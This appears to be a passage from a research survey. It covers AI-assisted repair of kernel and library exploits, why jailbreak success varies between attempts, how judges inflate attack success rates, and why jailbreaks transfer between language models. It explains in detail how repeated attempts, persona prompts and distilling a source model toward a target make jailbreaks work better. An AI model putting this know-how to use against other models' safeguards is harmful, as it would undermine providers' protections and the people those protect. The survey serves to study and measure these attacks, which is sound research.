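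According to CERT-EU, the researchers verified the flaw on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. The kernels ranged from version 6.12 to 6.18, a small part of the affected range. Nobody in these accounts reports running the exploit on kernels from throughout the period since 2017. Still, one unchanged exploit gave an ordinary user full control on all four distributions, while almost none of syzbot's test programs worked for an ordinary user on any distribution.

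CyberScoop reported that hundreds of other exploits for the flaw appeared within five days of its disclosure. Most seemed to be AI-made copies with cosmetic changes, and many others were just translations of the original into another programming language. They didn't extend the exploit to systems where it had failed, so their number isn't evidence that it needed adapting.

The patch undoes the 2017 change that introduced the flaw. Kernel developers committed it on 1 April, but no distribution had released a fixed kernel package by 30 April, when CERT-EU updated its advisory. The advisory recommended that administrators block programs in containers from using the relevant kernel feature. This stops the exploit but leaves the flaw in the kernel.

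### Repairing exploits automatically

Jiang and colleagues also built a tool that adapts kernel exploits, and applied it to the 90 failures. It repaired 56 of them, which raised the share of working combinations from 51% to 81%. The kernel's data had changed structure or position in 53 of the 56, and the code had changed in ten. Both had changed in seven.

In 11 of the 34 remaining cases, the analysis software couldn't run the exploit. The other 23 cases were harder to fix because the exploit's approach no longer worked on the target kernel. For example, one exploit took control by overwriting kernel data that Linux made read-only after version 4.9. The flaw was still there, so an attacker might have found another way to use it, but that would have required a largely new exploit.

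The tool took 11 hours on average to repair an exploit, but one exploit took about 90 hours and the others took between 39 minutes and a little over 6 hours.

Zou and colleagues' tool adapts test programs to a distribution's settings and to the rights of an ordinary user. It raised the average share of bugs that could be reproduced on a distribution from 19% to 31% as root, and from 0.9% to 12% as an ordinary user. The paper reports the second increase as 1,300%, which is correct but starts from an average of only two bugs per distribution. The more practical result is that, of a separate set of 282 bugs that looked dangerous in the development version, an ordinary user could trigger 53 on at least one distribution after the test programs were adapted. The team chose five of these 53 bugs and wrote a working exploit for each, although they turned off some kernel defences for four of them.

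### What AI models have changed

Language models have made it very cheap to repair some exploits that fail on other versions. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diffploit*, built a tool that gives a model the differences between a version where an exploit works and one where it fails. They started with exploits for 102 Java vulnerabilities. Only 30 of the exploits failed on at least one vulnerable version, but those 30 failed on 689 versions in total. With a limit of five minutes per version, the tool repaired 580 of the 689 cases (84.2%), at an average cost of $0.0014 in model fees per success. Without the tool, GPT-4o repaired 35% and DeepSeek-V3 repaired 38%.

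Neighbouring versions of a library often need the same repair, so the 580 successes represent far fewer separate problems. About two thirds of the successes involved five vulnerabilities. The tool handled every failing version for 20 of the 30 vulnerabilities and none for seven. It had trouble with exploits that needed specially constructed files, and with versions that had changed so much that an equivalent function was hard to find.

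The model might also have seen some of the repaired exploits in its training data. To test this, Chen, Xue and colleagues tried the tool on five vulnerabilities made public after the model's training data ended. It repaired the exploits for 310 of the 312 versions where they had failed, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its success, though five vulnerabilities are too few to establish a general rate.

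The Python cases were harder. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues gave AI agents the 127 versions on which the original exploit had failed. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, repaired the exploit for 74 of them (58.3%). An older tool that could only alter the exploit's input repaired it for 11. No agent repaired more than 37.9% of the cases where the exploit had to reach the flaw by a different path, as with Django 4.0.

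One agent succeeded 50.4% of the time when it had an exploit that works on another version and a description of the exploit's setup, but only 15.0% of the time without either. So an exploit that fails on the target version can still save an attacker a lot of work.

Newer models may depend on it less. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, published by Anthropic in June 2026) tested whether models could write new exploits for N-days, publicly known flaws that some users haven't yet patched, using the patches as a guide. Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which the team tested separately from the rest of the browser. The first took less than an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.6, the model behind the best agent in the Python test, wrote only one.

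Mythos Preview also wrote exploits for 8 of 21 Windows kernel flaws without the source code. Each exploit cost about $2,000 and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These experiments suggest a limit on the value of adapting old exploits, though they didn't measure adaptation. An attacker has little reason to spend more on repairing an old exploit than a new one for the same flaw would cost, and many attackers could already afford a new one. This limit applies only to flaws the model can exploit, and it exploited fewer than half in both tests.

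Shehada and Qian studied both writing and adapting exploits on Android. Their 17 AI-written exploits took a median of 14.3 hours and $321 in model fees, excluding flaws the model failed to exploit. After being adapted from virtual phones to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, the exploits succeeded in 12 of 14 trials. That is too few trials for a precise success rate, but it shows that the exploits can work on real phones too.

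An exploit that is easy to adapt is useful to an attacker only while the flaw remains on the target, and on phones this can be a long time. Shehada and Qian found eight cases in which a fix for one of the flaws reached one of the two Pixel models during their study, a median of 181 days after the Linux patch became public. Of the Pixel system software they examined, 64.1% was released with at least one of the flaws they had exploited, even though that flaw was already public. Android's security bulletins mentioned only three of the 17 flaws during the same period.

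## How reliable is an attack on a single AI model?

A jailbreak can fail on a model it worked on a minute earlier, even though the model's weights haven't changed. This happens because the software that runs the model picks words partly at random, and its arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. Software exploits have a similar problem because the contents of memory differ from one run to the next.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

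A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the chosen token in computing the next step. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), one different draw can therefore lead to a different reply. If a prompt gives a model a 30% chance of starting with an answer and a 70% chance of starting with a refusal, about three in ten attempts will start as answers, and most of those will probably continue that way.

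The temperature setting determines how randomly the software picks each token, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. The sampling seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used to pick tokens. The model gives the same answer each time if the weights, input, settings, seed and numerical details of the computation all stay the same.

Customers of an online service can't control the numerical details that affect a model's answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how rounding can change the answer to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. One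 customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even at temperature 0.

These rounding differences are usually too small to matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. When *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, the answers diverged at only a few token positions. So rounding is most likely to change the outcome when the model was already close to answering the prompt.

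Providers could make the arithmetic repeatable, but doing so would slow their servers. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's output fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed an exactly repeatable answer.

### How often the safety decision changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much this variation affects refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled all 70,080 answers as refusing, partly complying or fully complying.

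On average, 24.9% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 answers. The rate ranged from 18% for Google's Gemma 3 to 28% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Some of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial, hedged answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance lowers it to 17.8%.

Changing only the seed had less effect, especially at low temperatures. With the temperature fixed at 1, 19.4% of requests got more than one label over five attempts, compared with 7.8% at temperature 0. Part of that 7.8% came from the judge giving different labels to identical answers. This happened with at least nine of the 81 requests whose labels changed for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

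Larsen used plain requests without jailbreaks, and the models refused most of them. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while responses to requests about self-harm were among the most stable. So the "about a quarter" figure describes how consistently small models refuse, and is little evidence of how reliable a carefully made jailbreak is. Larger models may also behave differently.

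In the study, the model fully complied at least once in 20 answers for 454 combinations of harmful request and model, about 13% of the total. Among those combinations, it took a median of two attempts to get the model to comply. This median is the study's most alarming number, but it excludes the other 87% of combinations, in which the model never fully complied in 20 attempts.

### What repeated attempts add

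If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in 10 attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 29 attempts, the chance is over 95%. Even an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

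Real attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The middle column below shows what the formula predicts from the success rate for a single attempt.

| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
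| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

One likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over targets of very different difficulty. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 10%, but ten attempts at each request will succeed at least once on only 45% of them, and no number of attempts will succeed on more than half. When requests differ in difficulty, using the average in the formula always overestimates how many will succeed after repeated attempts.

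Attempts can also affect each other. At temperature 0, a second attempt is nearly a copy of the first. If the attacker tries again in the same conversation, the model's earlier refusal is part of its input. Automated attackers often rewrite a prompt after a refusal, so p changes between attempts and can rise.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replaced the single p with a separate one for each request. They assumed that these values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N on each request, the share of requests on which every attempt has failed is then roughly proportional to N^−α, where α is smaller when more requests have a p close to zero. If α is 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts will succeed on about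 60% of the remaining requests. If every request instead had a p of 0.1, 100 attempts would succeed on practically all the requests that remained after 10.

They tested this with three attack methods, two models and 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted what share of requests would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts, and were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. When they applied the simple formula to each request separately, the error was 12 points, because the formula treats a request that has failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. In the three cases they reported, reaching a 95% success rate took between 223 and 484 attempts per request.

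The setting in which a model is used can affect an attack's success more than the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

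### Average success and best-of-several success

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sampled ten answers to every prompt and had a judge score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it contained. They call the mean of the ten scores the jailbreak's "strength" and the highest score its "success".

Strength and success can rank prompts in opposite orders. A prompt that always gets a vague, partly useful answer scoring 0.4 has a strength and a success of 0.4. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one complete answer has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1.

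An attacker who wants one harmful answer, and can recognise it, needs only one of several attempts to succeed. But someone who plants instructions in a web page, hoping that a particular AI agent will read it once, needs a high average success rate, which is also closer to what exploit developers mean by reliability.

Researchers sometimes compare one attack's success rate over many attempts with another's on a single attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an established optimised attack. The new method could choose the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

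Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by giving a small Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from trying 50 times.

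An attack that succeeds less often on the first attempt may succeed more often after repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate on a single attempt was ahead by the 15th, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other. A success rate published for only one number of attempts can't show such a reversal. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates for several numbers of attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5.

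### How judges get it wrong

All these rates depend on which answers a human or automated judge counts as successes. The simplest automated judges look for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any answer without one as a success. Most recent studies use a language model as the judge instead.

A judge can miss real successes or count failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

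reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Counting failures as successes distorts the reported rate most when success is rare. If an attack works 1% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes, the reported rate will be 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. For a request that never works, this judge would still record at least one success in 50 attempts 92% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

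Judges can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and a judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge can still report success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Similarly, two judges often labelled Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response as harmful.

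People disagree about these labels too. In a study by Chang and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 1,200 answers as refusals or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

It is harder to judge whether an answer is harmful than whether it is a refusal. A model may agree to help but give wrong, vague or irrelevant information, and a jailbreak can itself make the model's answers worse. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found that counting every non-refusal had overstated harmful successes two- to threefold. The stricter count was also uncertain. When a larger judge model checked 52 high-scoring answers, it confirmed only 34 of the 46 that the original judge had labelled harmful. Agreement between the two judges on harmfulness was low (kappa = 0.15),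 although they agreed 96% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal.

Some of the requests used to test attacks are harmless. One widely used set of "harmful" prompts includes a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. When a model answers a harmless prompt, the attack success rate rises even though the model has done nothing its developer forbids.

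Judging each apparent success a second time can remove some false successes, but it can't recover successes that the first judge missed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) re-judged every apparent success in hundreds of thousands of attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

### The cost of a refusal

A 10% success rate can be good enough for a jailbreak but would be poor for an exploit against one important machine. When a model refuses a prompt, the service keeps running, and the attacker can usually try again within seconds for the price of another request. A failed exploit may crash its target and alert the owner.

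An attacker with a 10% success rate gets nine refusals on average before the first success, and the provider can record all of them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable. A provider can search such records for suspicious patterns and close the accounts responsible.

Account closures limit how much an attacker can gain by repeating an attack. Suppose an attacker has one account, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the provider closes the account with probability d. Even with no limit on attempts, the chance of succeeding before the account is closed is p / (p + (1 − p)d). If p is 10%, that chance is 69% when d is 5% and 36% when d is 20%. These values of d are only illustrative, and an attacker who can open new accounts gets further chances.

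The provider can also discover successful attacks afterwards, because the harmful answer came from its own servers. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had investigated a researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used a bypass to get genuinely dangerous content. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders couldn't have done the same review without its records.

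Closing accounts does less against indirect prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. It also can't stop someone from failing thousands of times unnoticed on a model they run on their own computer, but an attack they find this way still has to work on the provider's model.

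## Why can an attack made on one model work on another?

A software exploit carries over to another version when the faulty code is still there. Some inputs made to break one AI model also break another, even when different teams trained the two from random starting weights. Such models share no faulty code, and no particular weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. Some researchers explain the transfer by what separately trained models learn in common. Others have focused on why so many attacks fail to transfer.

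### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "cat" or "truck". Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that pictures altered to fool one classifier often fooled others too. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used this transfer to attack models whose weights they couldn't see.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theories that followed. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues worked out which properties of the data make attacks transfer between simple models. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues linked transfer to how complex the models are and how similarly they react to small changes in the input. The same year, Ilyas and colleagues found that different classifiers tend to learn the same "non-robust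 features". These patterns help predict the right category, but a change too small for a person to notice can disturb them. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the category, so two classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely to rely on some of the same fragile patterns. An alteration that disturbs a shared pattern then fools both classifiers.

These older results don't apply directly to language models. The words in a prompt can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a picture can. Developers also add refusal in post-training, whereas a classifier learns its categories from labelled pictures. The question of whether attacks transfer came up again in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of apparent nonsense that also jailbroke commercial chatbots.

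### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues studied what predicts whether a jailbreak that works on one language model will work on another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied each of 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts. They then gave every prompt to each model ten times and collected about two million answers.

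The conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) identifies two factors that affect transfer: the jailbreak's strength on the source model, measured by its average harmfulness score, and how similarly the two models represent harmless prompts.

A model's representation of a prompt is the list of numbers it computes from that prompt partway through its layers. Two models' lists can have different lengths, and the seventh number in one has nothing to do with the seventh in the other. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran the same 10,000 harmless prompts through both models and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the nearest representations. Drawing an arrow from every prompt to each of its neighbours gives one graph per model, and the similarity of the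 two models is:

similarity = arrows that appear in both graphs ÷ arrows that appear in at least one

Here is a small example with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Song about snow | Song about snow |
| Song about snow | Poem about rain | Cake recipe |

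Three arrows appear in both graphs. The last prompt's arrow differs between them, making five different arrows in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In the real test, a score of 0.5 means two models share about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5, while neighbours picked at random would score about 0.005.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the results for the two directions, with each model serving once as the source.

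Prediction was never poor between highly similar models. Between less similar models, it varied widely and was sometimes just as good. Angell (2026) described the correlation as loose in a February talk. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the paper presents as a sign that the pattern gets stronger as models grow. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so the evidence for this trend comes from only 15 pairs of models.

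This measure would be perfect even if only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, as long as those were the ten strongest on the source, so it isn't a carry-over rate. The finding shows that a similar model helps an attacker choose which prompts to try, but not how many of them will work. According to Angell, the success rate of these jailbreaks was quite low.

The kind of jailbreak also mattered. Persona-style attacks, which give the model a role or a persuasive reason to help, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request by encoding it. The 2026 abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes this to persona attacks using natural language to exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on one model's quirks. Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since a cipher can only work on a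 model that can decode it. In the talk, Angell showed a model that half understood a disguised request and gave a useless answer.

### Making one model more like another

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have other causes. Models from the same family tend to be more similar, and they may also have learned from the same data or from each other's answers. So Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained each source to imitate only its target's answers to harmless requests, a process called distillation. Because such training tends to weaken refusals, they also included refusals the source had written.

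The similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Transfer increased in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and for new attacks optimised on the source model. Angell said in the talk that the gain for optimised attacks was marginal in the smallest pair but about 50% or more in the larger ones.

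This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation, because each source model was compared with itself before and after the extra training. The target, the harmful requests and the judge also stayed the same. Differences in family, size or architecture therefore can't explain the change, so something about the extra training must have caused it.

For the fixed set, distillation made the source a better place to test attacks. Different prompts counted as strong on the source after distillation, and more of those worked on the target. No prompt became better at breaking the target, since the target never changed. The optimised attacks are more direct evidence that an attacker can make better attacks this way, because each one was newly made on the distilled source.

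It is still unclear whether similarity itself causes attacks to transfer. Distillation changes many things about a model, and Angell acknowledged before describing the experiment that similarity might only be a proxy for whatever drives transfer. In one result from the talk, a Qwen model that was very vulnerable to a well-known role-play jailbreak became much more resistant after learning from a Llama model's harmless answers. It had picked up some of the Llama model's refusal behaviour, and that alone could make it a better predictor of which attacks would work on the Llama model.

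Transfer also didn't closely track similarity during training. Similarity jumped early and then levelled off, while transfer changed somewhat differently. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer. They also tested only three pairs of models, with one training setup and one kind of optimised attack. Testing a source distilled from a third model would separate the effect of resembling the target from the effect of extra training in general.

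A listener at the talk raised the more basic objection that a model represents harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet responds to harmful ones in opposite ways. Angell agreed that someone could construct such a counterexample and said the team had used so much data for this reason. The paper's wording has also become more cautious. The 2025 version says that the increased similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the 2026 abstract says that deliberately increasing similarity "systematically increases" it.

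### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the model

Image jailbreaks are altered pictures that get a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to answer harmful requests. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and, independently, Rando and colleagues tried to make image jailbreaks that transfer between models. Their jailbreaks worked on the models they were made on but hardly ever on others. This was puzzling because altered pictures do transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks do transfer between language models.

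Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. A data-space attack changes the input, such as the words of a prompt, and a representation-space attack changes the numbers inside a model. In their account, data-space attacks can transfer because different models receive the input in the same form, but representation-space attacks generally don't unless the two models arrange their internal numbers in the same way.

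Two maps of the same city, one with north at the top and the other with east, show the difference. The instruction "go to the station" leads to the same place on both maps, but "go three centimetres up the page" leads to different places.

The mathematical version starts with a simple network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and then into one output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

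Here w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A second network uses the same representation rotated by a matrix Q, and adjusts its weights to compensate. It therefore gives exactly the same output as the first network for every possible input. Now compare the two kinds of attack:

- If the attacker changes the input, the outputs of both networks change by the same amount, because the networks respond identically to every input.
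- If the attacker adds a list of numbers δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if the rotation happens to preserve the effect of δ.

An attack almost never carries over if the second network's representations are a random rotation of the first's. Gupta and colleagues considered the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the first network for its size. Its effect on the second network averages zero, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way for the attacker. In either direction, the effect is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first network, where H is the size of the representations. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model has H = 4,096, which gives 1.2%. By their formula, the chance that the effect is even a tenth as large as on the first network is then less than three in a billion.

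The proof is more convincing about why attacks fail to transfer than about why they succeed. It assumes two networks that respond identically to every input, which guarantees that data-space attacks transfer perfectly. Real models don't, and the proof can't show why two of them would share a weakness to the same text. Gupta and colleagues expect models trained on similar data for similar purposes to respond in similar ways, which is close to the older idea of shared non-robust features. They also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

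The example also shows that "similar representations" can mean either that two models group prompts in the same way or that their representations also point in the same directions. Angell and colleagues' measure detects the first kind of similarity, which seems to be what matters for text jailbreaks. Rotation leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so the two networks would score a perfect 1 on this measure. An attack on one network's internal numbers would still almost certainly fail on the other, because such attacks also need the directions to match.

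### Testing the distinction

Alongside the proof, Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on three kinds of model.

One experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the pixels made using one copy worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Attacks on the internal layers worked on the copy they were made on but mostly failed on the others. Some attacks on the first layer did transfer a little, perhaps because the copies hadn't diverged much by that layer.

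For language models, the paper compared attacks within groups of models whose representations had the same length. These attacks put numbers directly into the model in place of words, which a customer of an online service can't do. Some worked well on the source model, but they were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others. The success rate on the source model also varied a lot between repeated runs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

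Researchers made text attacks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. One attack could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Attacks seemed to succeed more often when the source and target contained the same language model.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether attacks on a model's internal numbers transfer when the representations line up. They used one small Llama model and 12 checkpoints from training it further on three datasets. The attacks transferred consistently, often with the same success rate as on the source model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average between representations was above 0.9 for these models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. A second measure, which ignores rotation, was as high as 0.99 for some of the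 independent pairs, as expected if the models organise information alike but their representations point in different directions.

### Why image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer

Most of the vision-language models in these experiments have an encoder that turns the picture into numbers, a projector that converts these into a form the language model can use, and a language model that writes the answer. Text comes from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but a picture goes through a projector specific to one model. By the time an altered picture reaches the language model, it is therefore much like a change to the model's internal numbers.

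Gupta and colleagues tested this by comparing how different models represented the same 100 pictures. Just after the projector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer, the representations were similar again in models built on the same language model. When the team skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the numbers that go into the language model, the attacks transferred. This suggests that transfer fails at the projector. But those attacks weren't pictures that anyone could upload, so they don't show that a transferable image jailbreak of this kind is possible.

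This explanation has some gaps. A classifier's early layers are also specific to that classifier, yet pixel attacks do transfer between classifiers. Whether pixels act as a shared input therefore depends on the kind of model, and researchers can only tell by measuring how well its representations match those of other models. The models that Rando and colleagues tested also process images and text together from the start, without a separate projector. Gupta and colleagues didn't test that design, and can only suggest that its image representations also differ too much between models for attacks to transfer.

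Some altered pictures have also transferred between vision-language models. In the examples Gupta and colleagues list, the researchers made changes with a recognisable meaning, tried only to provoke toxic text in general, or aimed at one specific case instead of a jailbreak for any request. They say it is unclear which of these differences matters, so in their 2025 paper they call aligned representations one sufficient condition for internal attacks to transfer and say there may be others. The abstract of the revised version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), goes further and calls alignment "the deciding mechanism".

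### Attacks that fit their source too closely

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes failures to transfer to overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. An automated search for an attack can overfit to the source model in a similar way. It keeps changing the text until the attack works on that model, but nothing in the search favours changes that would also work on other models, so the result may depend on details of the source model's weights.

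Lin and colleagues observed this by removing parts of a prompt and measuring how much this changed the model's judgement of the prompt's intent. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the source and the 13-billion-parameter version as the target. For one harmful request, the two most revealing words together accounted for 58% of the total effect on the source. Adding an optimised string of text reduced their share to 15%. The string itself accounted for 63%, and the source answered. On the target, the string accounted for only 35%, and the model refused.

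The order of the string mattered too. Swapping its two halves reduced its share on the source model from 63% to 40%. A jailbreak that rewrote the request in ordinary language also lost influence on the target model, where the added text's share fell from 67% to 43%.

These measurements illustrate the idea more than they test it, because they come from one request and two models of the same family. The shares also show which parts of a prompt affect a model's judgement, and those may not be the parts that make it refuse. As further support, Lin and colleagues report that a method they designed to avoid this dependence on the source was effective against proprietary models.

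### What each explanation accounts for

The three explanations are compatible. An optimised attack may exploit some weaknesses that many models share and others that only the source model has. How well it transfers would then depend on how much it relies on the shared weaknesses. The table compares each explanation with the main observations.

| Observation | Shared representations (Angell and colleagues) | Input or internal attack (Gupta and colleagues) | Overfitting (Lin and colleagues) |
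|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-style prompts transfer more than ciphers | Explains it | Doesn't, since both are text | Doesn't, since neither has to be fitted to one model |
| An optimised text attack works on one Llama 2 model and fails on another | Doesn't, if the attack is strong and the models are similar | Doesn't, since text attacks can transfer | Explains it |
| Image jailbreaks fail while text attacks transfer between the same models | Untested on pictures | Explains it | Only if pictures overfit much more than text |
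| Attacks transfer better in one direction than the other | Similarity is the same in both directions | Doesn't address it | Doesn't address it |

Overfitting seems to explain why attacks fail to transfer better for optimised text than for images. Making an attack on several models at once should reduce overfitting, because details of any one model's weights help less. This should improve the transfer of image jailbreaks if overfitting is the main obstacle. But when Schaeffer and colleagues made image jailbreaks on eight varied vision-language models together, the jailbreaks still showed little or no transfer. In Gupta and colleagues' classifier tests, using up to seven source models made no clear difference.

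The last row of the table comes from Ball and colleagues, who generated 10,000 attack strings on each of four small language models. Strings transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than in the other direction. They describe the Llama model as more strongly aligned, so part of the difference may be that the Qwen model is easier to jailbreak.

Ball and colleagues base their own explanation on the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Other researchers had found that adding this difference to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Ball and colleagues found that attack strings transferred more often if the request by itself activated the refusal direction weakly, and if the string pushed the model's state strongly away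 from that direction. In every model, similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string made for one also worked on the other.

Quite different jailbreaks may act on the same part of a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used one type of jailbreak to derive a correction to a model's internal activations. The correction also made other types less effective, even when their wording had little in common.

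## How often do attacks transfer between different developers' models?

Published transfer rates between different developers' models range from 0% to almost 90%. They vary mostly because researchers tried different attacks and because some target models resist attacks of any kind better than others.

### The result that made transfer famous

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran an automated search on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families for text strings that would get them to comply with 25 harmful requests. They then added the strings to 388 other requests and sent these prompts to commercial models whose weights they didn't have. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

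| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One string, made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
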